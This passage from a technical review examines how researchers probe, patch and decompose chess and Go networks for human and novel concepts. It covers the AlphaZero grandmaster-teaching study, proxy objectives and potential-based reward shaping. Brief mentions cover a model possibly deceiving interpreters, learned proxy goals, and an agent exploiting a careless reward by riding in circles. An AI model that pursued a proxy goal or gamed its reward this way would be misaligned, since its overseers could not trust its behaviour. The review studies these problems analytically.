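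This account fits how AlphaZero trains, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The tests start only a few moves from the end of the game, so search can often find the right reply by reaching a finished game, without recognising a bridge. In those cases, an early pass shows calculation rather than knowledge of the concept. Lovering and colleagues also concede that a single rule, to block any chain that is about to win, would cover all the helpful patterns. They date the first improvement in each measure by a 5% rise over its baseline, although a pass rate and a probe's accuracy may rise at different speeds.

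Probes detected the same pattern best in the final layers when it was connected to the edges, so that using it would win at once, and in the middle layers when it stood alone and could only help later in the game. Networks with two and four layers showed the same difference. Lovering and colleagues suggest that recognizing an immediate win depends on more of the board and so needs more layers, or that an immediate win bears directly on the next move and so is represented near the output. They see a similar order in the AlphaZero chess results, where check is easiest to detect in late layers and imbalance in early ones, though they sorted the chess concepts informally.

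By contrast, the trained program still played into dead and captured cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes detected these cells less well. The training target may explain this, because it rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position from self-play, almost every move had a value above 0.98, and the program took longer to win than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Human players learn to avoid dead cells because a wasted move can lose a close game, but once the game is decided, recognizing these cells doesn't improve the network's result. This is consistent with networks acquiring human concepts only as far as those concepts help with the result.

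Lovering and colleagues did not test whether changing the network's encoding of a pattern changes how the program plays, so it is unknown whether the program plays well because of that encoding.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, made that kind of intervention for one Go concept, the ladder. In a ladder, an attacker repeatedly puts a group in atari. Each time the defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, the attacker takes it away, alternating sides. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones already stands on the path, the group connects to it and escapes. Such a stone, called a ladder breaker, can be many points away from where the ladder begins.

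Beginners learn ladders quickly, but Go programs have long found them hard, and in Tomlin and colleagues' study ladders were the least readable of the four board patterns. Programmers have often included ladder information in a program's input. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the original AlphaGo's input included the status of ladders. Wu's appendix shows that KataGo's input also marks stones that a ladder would capture, along with liberties and areas that are certain to be alive. As with territory, finding these concepts inside KataGo would not show that it had learned them unaided. Du chose Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, because it receives only the stones from the last eight positions and the side to move.

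Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differ only in whether there is a ladder breaker. Averaging log probabilities, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. So the network can read at least simple ladders in a single pass, without search.

To find where it does so, Du used activation patching. The network runs on the board without a breaker, but some of its activations are replaced by those from the board with one. The effect of the patch is

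(log p after the patch − log p without a breaker) / (log p with a breaker − log p without a breaker)

where p is the probability of the ladder move. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the full effect of a breaker scores 100%.

Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, roughly equivalent to cutting the probability of the ladder move from 40% to 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer in any direction. The breaker in Du's example is far enough away that its influence needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, so channel 118 registers the breaker about as early as the design allows.

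This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because changing the activations changes the preferred move. It also shows that a human concept can map imperfectly onto a network's parts. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to detect a stone that could break a ladder, while other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder to break. It also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and the other three appear to have their own channels. The network handled ladders less well when they began with more or fewer stones than in the tests, whereas a player who understands ladders needs only one idea for all these cases.

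How channel 118 gets its information is mostly unexplained. Du identified 154 contributing layer-channel pairs, but together they recovered only 31.5% of the ladder effect.

These experiments also concern the policy head. Du examined the value head's weights and found that it draws on two offset checkerboard patterns spread over the board, one for positive and one for negative contributions. This explains how the information is stored, but not what the network computes to produce it. The most natural hypothesis is that the network counts territory near the end of the game, which Du lists as a question for future work.

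In a comment on the post, a Go programmer reported that an older, smaller network, trained only to predict human moves, had a feature that a Go player would recognise as predicted territory. The programmer doubts that Leela Zero counts liberties literally. Expert players care more about how many moves a capture would take, and capturing a group with two liberties may take three moves if the opponent must first play a preparatory move. A probe for the literal liberty count could then score poorly on a network that has the more useful concept, much as with king safety in Stockfish's network.

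### Splitting KataGo's evaluation into groups of stones

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) study KataGo's value output, which estimates White's chance of winning. They convert this probability p into a score, v = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when both players are equally likely to win. Then they remove stones from the board and record how v changes.

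An interaction is the part of the score that a set of stones contributes jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. For two stones A and B it is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

If the four scores are 1.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 0.6. For a larger set S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets T:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

This measures an AND relation, which disappears if any stone in the set is missing. Zhou and colleagues add OR relations, which hold as long as at least one stone is present. Each stone analysed doubles the number of boards needed, so they analysed ten stones per position, five of each colour, using 1,024 boards, and left the other stones in place.

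Most interactions turned out to be close to zero, and about 100 to 250 were enough to reproduce KataGo's scores on the altered boards. That is still too many for a person to study. The researchers therefore looked for combinations of stones that recur in many interactions and gave each combination T a share of their effects:

φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) · [I_and(S) + I_or(S)], summed over all sets S that contain T

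The researchers annotated 50 combinations of stones with guidance from professional Go players, who then interpreted a selection. Some made sense to the players. In one game, adding a white stone to a useful combination lowered its value, and the players agreed that the extra stone was a wasted move. In another, KataGo's evaluation gave more weight to a stone that protected four others than to one the players also considered nearly useless. The players could not explain other results. For example, swapping a single stone in one combination changed its score for White from +1.34 to −1.71.

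Zhou and colleagues hope that such cases contain knowledge that people could learn, but the cases could also be artefacts. Removing stones produces boards with five more stones of one colour than the other, which rarely occur in real games. The researchers noticed that KataGo's scores flatten out on such boards, and corrected for this by subtracting an adjustable amount. They also penalised interactions among many stones to simplify the results. The numbers the players saw therefore depend partly on these choices. A good fit is not strong evidence either, because with enough AND terms the method can reproduce any function of ten stones exactly. Before a puzzling combination could count as Go knowledge, the study would need to show that it predicts something new, such as the result of games in which it appears.

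### Recent work around KataGo

Little research from 2025 or 2026 looks inside KataGo for concepts. An appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) compared its activations layer by layer to find where it misjudges certain positions. In *TReC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use its layers to compare two moves from the same position. They subtract the activations before each move from those after it, and measure how closely the two changes point in the same direction. Across 680 positions from five professional games, this similarity depended only weakly on how close together the moves were, with a median rank correlation of −0.19. In one position, two of the three layers showed greater similarity to the expert's choice for a move five points away than for either of two adjacent moves. KataGo's activations evidently reflect more than a move's location, but Li and colleagues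 do not identify what else they reflect, and the probing study they cite for Go is the 2022 paper.

Most other recent projects use KataGo to evaluate positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, use its predictions of who will own each point to measure how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on each other. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a language model trained on Go commentary and 10 million positions annotated by KataGo. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs reviews from the Go Teaching Ladder with KataGo's win rates, scores and ownership estimates. Such pairs could give future probes better labels than single words, because a researcher could check whether a comment fits the position.

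Press and Golubev provide a rough comparison of Go and chess. They had language models write short programs that each test a position for one feature, then kept the features found more often in winning positions than in losing ones, as scored by KataGo for Go and Stockfish for chess. In Go, these included estimates of territory from nearby stones and counts of stones in groups with only one or two liberties. They then tested whether the features could separate good continuations from bad ones in new positions. The results were similar and not very strong in both games, with the best set scoring 0.314 in Go and 0.296 in chess, where 1 is perfect. The method finds features that accompany good evaluations, but it doesn't examine activations, so it can't show whether KataGo computes those features.

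## The case that the best of what the network knows lies outside human concepts

A linear probe needs labels, so a study that uses labels for human concepts can find only those concepts. AlphaZero plays much better than the people who supplied the labels, and part of that difference may come from ideas they have no name for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, preprint 2023, published 2025) describes a way to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters. McGrath, who led the probing study of AlphaZero, is a coauthor.

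Schut and colleagues describe human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H contains the concepts people have and the abilities that come with them, and M contains the machine's. Probing studies explore the overlap, while Schut and colleagues look for the part of M outside H, written M − H. They claim that M − H is not empty in chess and that people can learn from it. Their best-known example is from Go, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the top professional Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge.

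A machine could outplay people through sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues leave out computing power and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. Under this definition, a new way of trading material against king safety qualifies, even though beginners learn both concepts.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper on language models, takes the same view further. It argues that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like concepts in networks, and that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. Schut and colleagues don't need new words because strong chess players are used to learning ideas from example positions.

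### Solving for a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it must help with some task and contain nothing superfluous. They represent each concept as a vector with one weight for each activation in a layer, as in a linear probe. They set the weights using AlphaZero's search instead of labels.

From a given position, the search settles on a line of play, which is a sequence of the moves it rates best for both sides. The search tree also contains lines that did worse, with lower values or fewer visits. The researchers run the positions along both lines through the network and record one layer's activations: z⁺ₜ after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ after t moves of a worse one. Then they solve for v:

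minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, as in the sparsity penalty, and T is the length of the line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the worse one. A vector of zeros satisfies this trivially, so a working version has to require a minimum gap.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the required gap were 1. The activations are (3, 1, 4) and then (4, 2, 4) along the chosen line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (2, 3, 3) along the worse line. The first activation is 2 higher on the chosen line at both steps, and neither of the other two is consistently higher. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) produces a gap of exactly 1 at both steps, and no vector with a smaller total weight does. The candidate concept is then whatever the first activation responds to.

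This form of the constraint suits plans to achieve something, such as more active pieces. For plans to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between those may be arbitrary. Many vectors can separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers also add worse lines that branch off from the chosen one after one move, two moves and so on, each of which rules out some accidental solutions.

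Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by collecting positions from its own games on which two versions, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They also tested the method on concepts with known labels, and it found good vectors from little data.

Search chooses the line that AlphaZero estimates will lead to a better result than the others, so a vector could satisfy the constraints just by tracking that estimate, without representing any particular plan. The filters that the researchers apply next give some protection against this weakness.

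### Where AlphaZero's games go beyond human ones

Before solving for vectors, the researchers had to decide which layers to search. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through the network, using 17,184 so that the sample size would not limit the result. For each layer, they stacked the activations into a matrix and computed its rank, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation is always twice another, together they add only one to the rank.

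| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the main network) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and about 3% more at layer 23, so Schut and colleagues searched those two layers. They take the difference as evidence that M − H, the knowledge AlphaZero has and humans lack, is not empty. More varied positions could also raise the rank (the number of directions), but Schut and colleagues point out that the rank at the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human games.

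That answers only part of the objection. The rank of the input depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares, and only weakly on how those pieces combine. Two collections of games can use the same squares and still contain very different positions. Both columns also describe AlphaZero's activations, so an extra direction shows that AlphaZero's games reach kinds of positions that are rare in human games. A grandmaster might understand those positions perfectly well.

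Layers 20 and 21, whose sizes match AlphaZero's value head, show almost no difference, but layer 20 is already at its maximum, so it could not show one. The evidence for extra knowledge is therefore clearer in the part of the network that chooses moves than in the part that judges positions.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most vectors that come out of the optimisation are useless, since they may describe a single position or restate a familiar idea. The first filter keeps a concept only if another network can learn it. For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the same inequalities hold between the chosen line and a worse one. The student is an earlier saved version of AlphaZero, the latest that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. Training adjusts the student to reduce

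loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training prototypes x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's move probabilities π are from the teacher's. The researchers then count how often the two prefer the same move on prototypes that the student has not seen. For comparison, they teach another student with random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students taught with prototypes learned much more than students taught with random positions. After fifty passes over a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This comparison guards against vectors that only track AlphaZero's estimate of the result, since their prototypes should teach no better than random positions. Students taught with prototypes also improved more when tested on random positions, so some of the benefit must come from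 the prototypes being instructive in general and not from one specific concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tests novelty. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, gives directions h₁, h₂, … for the human games and a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero's. The score compares how well the first k directions of each set can rebuild the concept vector:

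novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each term is the squared error left after choosing the best coefficients β or γ. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

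The bar for novelty is fairly low. The vectors come from activations in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage in rebuilding them, and any positive difference is enough to pass. The score also has the same weakness as the rank comparison, because it measures how typical a concept is of AlphaZero's games relative to human ones, so a sacrifice that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to play could count as novel.

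### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues gave the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players, all current or former holders of world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, names the players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues keep the individual results anonymous.

In phase 1, each player solved puzzles made from the prototypes of three or four concepts, four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, the player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's lines. In phase 3, the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this includes the first set twice, and each player saw 24 to 31 different positions.

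| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Published gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last gain should be 9 points, since 7 of 15 is 47% and 6 of 16 is 38%. Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards.

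Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, citing a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit their own counts. If the changes are whole numbers, the smallest standard error consistent with those counts and that average is about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by their figure. In a cruder test that uses only the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, either way, would occur about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

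### A detour that moves one pawn

In one puzzle, the grandmaster uses White's ninth move to put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

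The point becomes clear several moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, and the bishop behind it now attacks the queen. White captures the knight with a pawn, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together, plus a pawn.

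White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn on h7, the same sacrifice would leave White lost, so the sacrifice works only because of the bishop's detour.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but they see its use here to prepare a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage as new. In a second puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn right beside his own king to open the position. They concede that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3, which is encouraging but too little evidence to show that the player had found a common idea.

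The Lichess post offers a simpler explanation of why grandmasters miss such moves. Its author thinks that people often know a concept and notice it in the position but overlook a critical move further down the line. In this puzzle, a player may know that a pawn on h6 weakens the king and still not see the capture on g4 four moves ahead. AlphaZero's advantage would then come from calculation, which Schut and colleagues set aside when defining superhuman knowledge.

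This explains the low scores in phase 1 better than it explains the gains in phase 3. Studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world champion calculate better, but it could make them take moves like the bishop's detour seriously enough to calculate them.

### What else could raise the scores

The players may have learned something more general than the concepts, since seeing a dozen solutions full of quiet moves and odd sacrifices would lead anyone to look for more of them. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming may explain part of the gain, but answer that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but the study has no control group to test it. One could show other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then give them the same phase 3 puzzles. The researchers made essentially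 this comparison for the student networks, with random positions as the control.

Differences in difficulty are another possible cause, because phase 3 used new puzzles to prevent players from remembering the answers. Random allocation prevents a systematic bias towards easier puzzles at the end, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one unusually hard position changes a score by 25 percentage points. The players also worked on different concepts, so they can't be compared on the same material. Schut and colleagues chose this design because they could not tell in advance which concepts people could learn, and wanted to try as many as the players' time allowed. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

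A more basic issue is that the study counted a puzzle as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so it measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as better chess. The positions came from disagreements between two versions of AlphaZero that were both far stronger than any human, and in some of them the alternatives may be nearly equal. A grandmaster who found an equally good move would get no credit. Schut and colleagues note that people play for different ends and may prefer a move that causes trouble for an opponent who is tired or short of time. Another strong engine could judge the moves the grandmasters chose, but the researchers have kept the individual answers private.

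Outsiders cannot repeat the search for concepts in AlphaZero either, but they can try something similar on Leela. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea of concepts in move sequences to Leela, with code that anyone can run. It trains a dictionary of features meant to highlight differences between sets of activations, and sorts the strategic concepts it finds into a taxonomy.

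### New concepts or new weightings

Even if the grandmasters did learn what the vectors represent, it may not be a new concept. Schut and colleagues use familiar terms in their descriptions: weaknesses, piece placement, space and sacrifice. They also built a graph that links each discovered vector to known concepts. It links the vector behind the two puzzles to Stockfish's space term and to recapturing material. In another example, most players would continue attacking the king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Manoeuvring across the board is a standard idea, though it is surprising that AlphaZero chooses it when the enemy king looks so weak.

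The researchers largely agree with this reading. They suspect that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They give two arguments for still calling the result new. First, any description in words will resemble old ideas, because the words already stand for old ideas. Second, a familiar idea can become a new one when it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces that has its own considerations.

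Verbal descriptions can't settle the matter, for the reason given in the first argument, but that reason also makes the claim of novelty hard to refute. The second argument is stronger. Much of a grandmaster's skill consists of knowing when general principles fail, so a new set of exceptions could be very useful. But this claim is more modest than the picture of two sets suggests. If AlphaZero's advantage lies mainly in how it weighs and combines known concepts, someone could in principle explain its judgements in human terms, though the explanation might be long and full of exceptions. Such an explanation would be impossible if the vectors stand for properties that no combination of known concepts captures. The grandmaster study can't distinguish these possibilities, because players could learn from examples in either case.

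### Learning from engines without opening them

People also learn from these programs by playing and studying with them. In Go, Cerioli and colleagues applied their measure of strategic tension to professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fate of one area depends strongly on others. It rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled above its earlier level. Recent professionals come close to Leela Zero on this measure.

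This supports the claim that people can absorb a machine's way of playing, and it happened without anyone extracting vectors. But the rise began around 2008, when much weaker search-based programs were appearing, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play, since random moves produce more tension than professionals' moves do. In balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middlegame, while the error rates of a group of engines seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than the engines do.

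Schut and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero in each puzzle to learn why it rejects them. For language models, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a conversation in which the model tracks what its user understands and teaches accordingly. They acknowledge that this method may give a less complete picture of the model and depends on its cooperation, so it is less suitable where the model might be deceptive and the stakes are high.

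### Why human concepts fade in late layers

Lomasov and colleagues present a different kind of evidence that strong networks depart from human thinking. They call the late layers of a chess transformer "alien" because human concepts become hard to read there. The network, which has 18 layers and 270 million parameters, plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned by supervised training on annotated human games, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), so anything alien in it did not come from self-play.

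Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts, including control of the centre, open lines and knight outposts. One of their three probes, adapted from Schut and colleagues, looks for a sparse vector that scores positions with the concept higher than positions without it. In layers 2 to 5, this probe was right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, and guessing would give about 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

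A more mundane explanation is that the network may have used the information and then discarded it, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for the few concepts that fade in AlphaZero's late layers. The network here receives a position and a candidate move and has to rate the move, so by layer 15, close to the output, it may need little besides the rating. This kind of fall would occur even in a network that used only human concepts.

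The design of the probes makes this explanation more likely. Two of the three read only the activations attached to the candidate move, where the network prepares its answer. Information about the position could remain elsewhere in the layer without affecting their scores. The third probe reads the whole layer, but it gives each place in the input sequence a single weight and sums the results, which blurs the differences between squares. It scored only 57–67% on ordinary chess, well below the other two, although it had access to everything they did, so its failures reflect the limits of the probe more than those of the network.

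Lomasov and colleagues also write that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers within one finished network, which does not show how its concepts change with playing strength. McGrath and colleagues compared versions of AlphaZero of different strengths and found that most of the human concepts they tested became easier to read from the network as it improved.

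The results on Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions, are even weaker evidence of superhuman knowledge. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 10–20% in Chess960, but the accuracies they publish fall by 1 to 12 percentage points, or about 8 on average. The test set is small, with 40 positions for each concept. The network is rated about 2750 at ordinary chess but plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, so the fact that its concepts are harder to read in Chess960 is not a sign that it knows something we don't.

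Failing to find six human concepts does not by itself show that other concepts have replaced them. If the late layers keep only what is used to compute the output, every intermediate quantity should fade there, whether or not people have a name for it, leaving little beyond the rating of the move. If the late layers instead hold alien concepts, researchers should be able to find features there that affect the rating and that no combination of human concepts predicts. The vectors that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero's last layers are candidates for such features. But their novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with human games and does not test whether known concepts could predict the same values.

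## The case that a concept found inside is not the objective

The first two views disagree about which concepts a strong network contains. A third view holds that even a complete list of those concepts would not show what the evaluation is for. A weather model uses air pressure to forecast rain because falling pressure often comes before it. In the same way, a value network may contain material and king safety because they help predict who will win. Finding material inside the network therefore does not show that the program's objective is to keep its pieces.

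Schut and colleagues use a similar distinction in their search for new concepts. They assume that all of AlphaZero's plans have the same terminal goal, the best possible result. In a given kind of position, a plan also has instrumental goals, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board, which matter only because they help achieve that result. On this account, every concept they extracted is instrumental.

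Two players can have the same terminal goal but different instrumental ones. Schut and colleagues observe that a grandmaster with a winning position often simplifies it to finish quickly and avoid risk. AlphaZero sometimes prefers a slow strategic win because its training doesn't reward speed. The two would therefore pay attention to different things, although both are trying to win the game.

### Two hypotheses about the value head

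The third view becomes easier to test if it is set against a rival. Let s be a position, z the final result of the game, and c₁, c₂ and so on the values of various concepts in s. The two hypotheses are:

Expected result: v(s) = E[z | s]

Concept sum: v(s) = tanh(w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + b)

E[z | s] is the average result of self-play games that reach s. The concept sum uses the same weights w in every position, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. McGrath and colleagues fit a formula like the concept sum to AlphaZero's value head as an approximation, without proposing that the network computes it. Under the E[z | s] hypothesis, an extra rook counts only as far as it improves the chances of winning, whereas under the concept-sum hypothesis it adds the same amount to the sum in every position.

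In Schut and colleagues' grandmaster study, one queen sacrifice works only when Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Both positions have the same piece counts, so a sum of material alone gives them the same value, even though the sacrifice works in only one.

Adding a king safety term for the pawn helps less than one might expect. Because its weight is fixed, moving the pawn from h7 to h6 has to change the sum S (before squeezing) by the same amount before and after the sacrifice:

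S(after, h6) − S(after, h7) = S(before, h6) − S(before, h7)

The pawn's position makes a modest difference before the sacrifice and decides the game afterwards. A fixed weight large enough for the second case would make a pawn on h6 look disastrous in the many ordinary games where it is harmless. The expected result doesn't depend on a fixed weight, so it can reflect how much the pawn's position matters in each case.

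One could defend the concept sum by defining king safety so that the pawn on h6 counts only when enough attackers are nearby. That would work, but it moves the difficulty into the definition. If researchers could define concepts however they liked, they could make the expected result itself a concept, and the two hypotheses would be the same. The concept sum is therefore testable only if researchers settle the list of concepts in advance.

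### Why ordinary positions cannot decide between them

In most positions, the side with more material is also more likely to win. Take an invented set of 100,000 positions in which material M is +1 or −1 equally often. The expected result R equals M in all but 100 of them, which are sound sacrifices where R has the opposite sign. Suppose a layer stores only R. A probe for material that reads off R is wrong by 2 in each of the 100 sacrifices, so its total squared error is 400, compared with 100,000 for always guessing the average. Its r² is therefore 0.996, which would usually be taken as strong evidence that the layer represents material. Without the sacrifices, r² would be exactly 1, and more data of the same kind would never reveal that the layer stores only R.

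Real probes do much worse than this, but their errors can be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined a probe that predicts Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's tenth layer, looking at the worst 0.05% of its errors on the test positions. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often without giving up anything in return. Stockfish's formula still counts the queen because its search handles captures. AlphaZero's activations apparently reflected that the queen was about to be captured.

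In those positions, the layer was closer to the result of the game than the label was, and the overall r² of more than 0.75 didn't show this. But a dozen positions of one type don't establish the first hypothesis, because a concept sum that counted material after the next capture would handle them equally well.

### How a proxy could survive training

Training checks a network's outputs only on the positions that come up, so a network could in principle learn a proxy for the game's result. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general problem with a maze. A program earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so a program that heads for doors and one that heads for red objects do equally well. They behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and something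 else is red.

Hubinger and colleagues call such a stand-in a proxy, and give two reasons to expect proxies. Many objectives fit the same training data, and only one is intended. Proxies also save computation. For example, a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, whereas a child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Material is useful to chess players for much the same reason, since they can count pieces in seconds but can rarely calculate to the end of the game.

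Unlike the maze program's training, which scores only where the program goes, AlphaZero's training compares the value head's output directly with the game's result. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this arrangement, in which programmers write the search and train a model to predict the objective. Such training favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to a good move. A value head that overrates queens is therefore penalised whenever self-play reaches a sound queen sacrifice. In the invented set of positions above, outputting M instead of R would add only 0.004 to the average squared error per position, but training would continue to penalise that error.

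This makes a crude proxy unlikely in positions that self-play reaches often. It does much less to rule one out elsewhere because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the training data don't determine what the model should predict in situations unlike any it has seen.

### A bonus for material that leaves the best moves unchanged

Rewarding a chess program for material would be an example of reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way because a single result at the end gives a learner little guidance. Careless bonuses can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a program learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles because it earned a reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. A chess program that earned 0.1 on every move for each extra pawn could likewise gain by dragging out won games.

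Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give each position a potential Φ, which here will be 0.3 times White's lead in material, measured in pawns. When the game is over, Φ is 0. A move from position s to position s′ earns White Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Black gets the opposite amount. (In the general formula, a discount factor multiplies Φ(s′). It is 1 in this example.) White earns 0.3 for capturing a pawn but has to pay it back on losing one, or when the game ends. Over a whole game, the intermediate terms cancel:

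[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_last)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the position where the counting starts, so White cannot increase it by choosing different moves.

Now suppose material is level and White has two plans. One wins a pawn but leads to a draw, while the other wins the game by sacrificing the queen for pieces worth two points less.

| Plan | Bonus for the plan | Value afterwards, result only | Value afterwards, with bonus | Total with bonus |
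|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a pawn, then draw | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Sacrifice the queen, then win | −0.6 | +1 | +1.6 | +1 |

The totals are the same as without the bonus, so White still sacrifices the queen. The value function, however, has changed to

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

This happens because a value function counts only future rewards, and White has already received the bonus for the material in hand. Suppose that in ordinary positions an extra pawn raises the expected result by 0.2. In this program's value function, the same pawn lowers the value by 0.1. A researcher who fitted weights to the value function could conclude that the program avoids winning pawns, even though its designers reward it for winning them. Klassen mentions that if the potential equals the original value function, the new value function is zero in every position, although the best moves are still the same.

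Ng and colleagues' theorem covers a single decision maker, but chess has two players. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extended the theorem to games with any number of players in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. A potential-based bonus shifts each player's value by that player's potential but doesn't change the equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Lu and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus changes the equilibria in at least some games.

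### What moves alone cannot reveal

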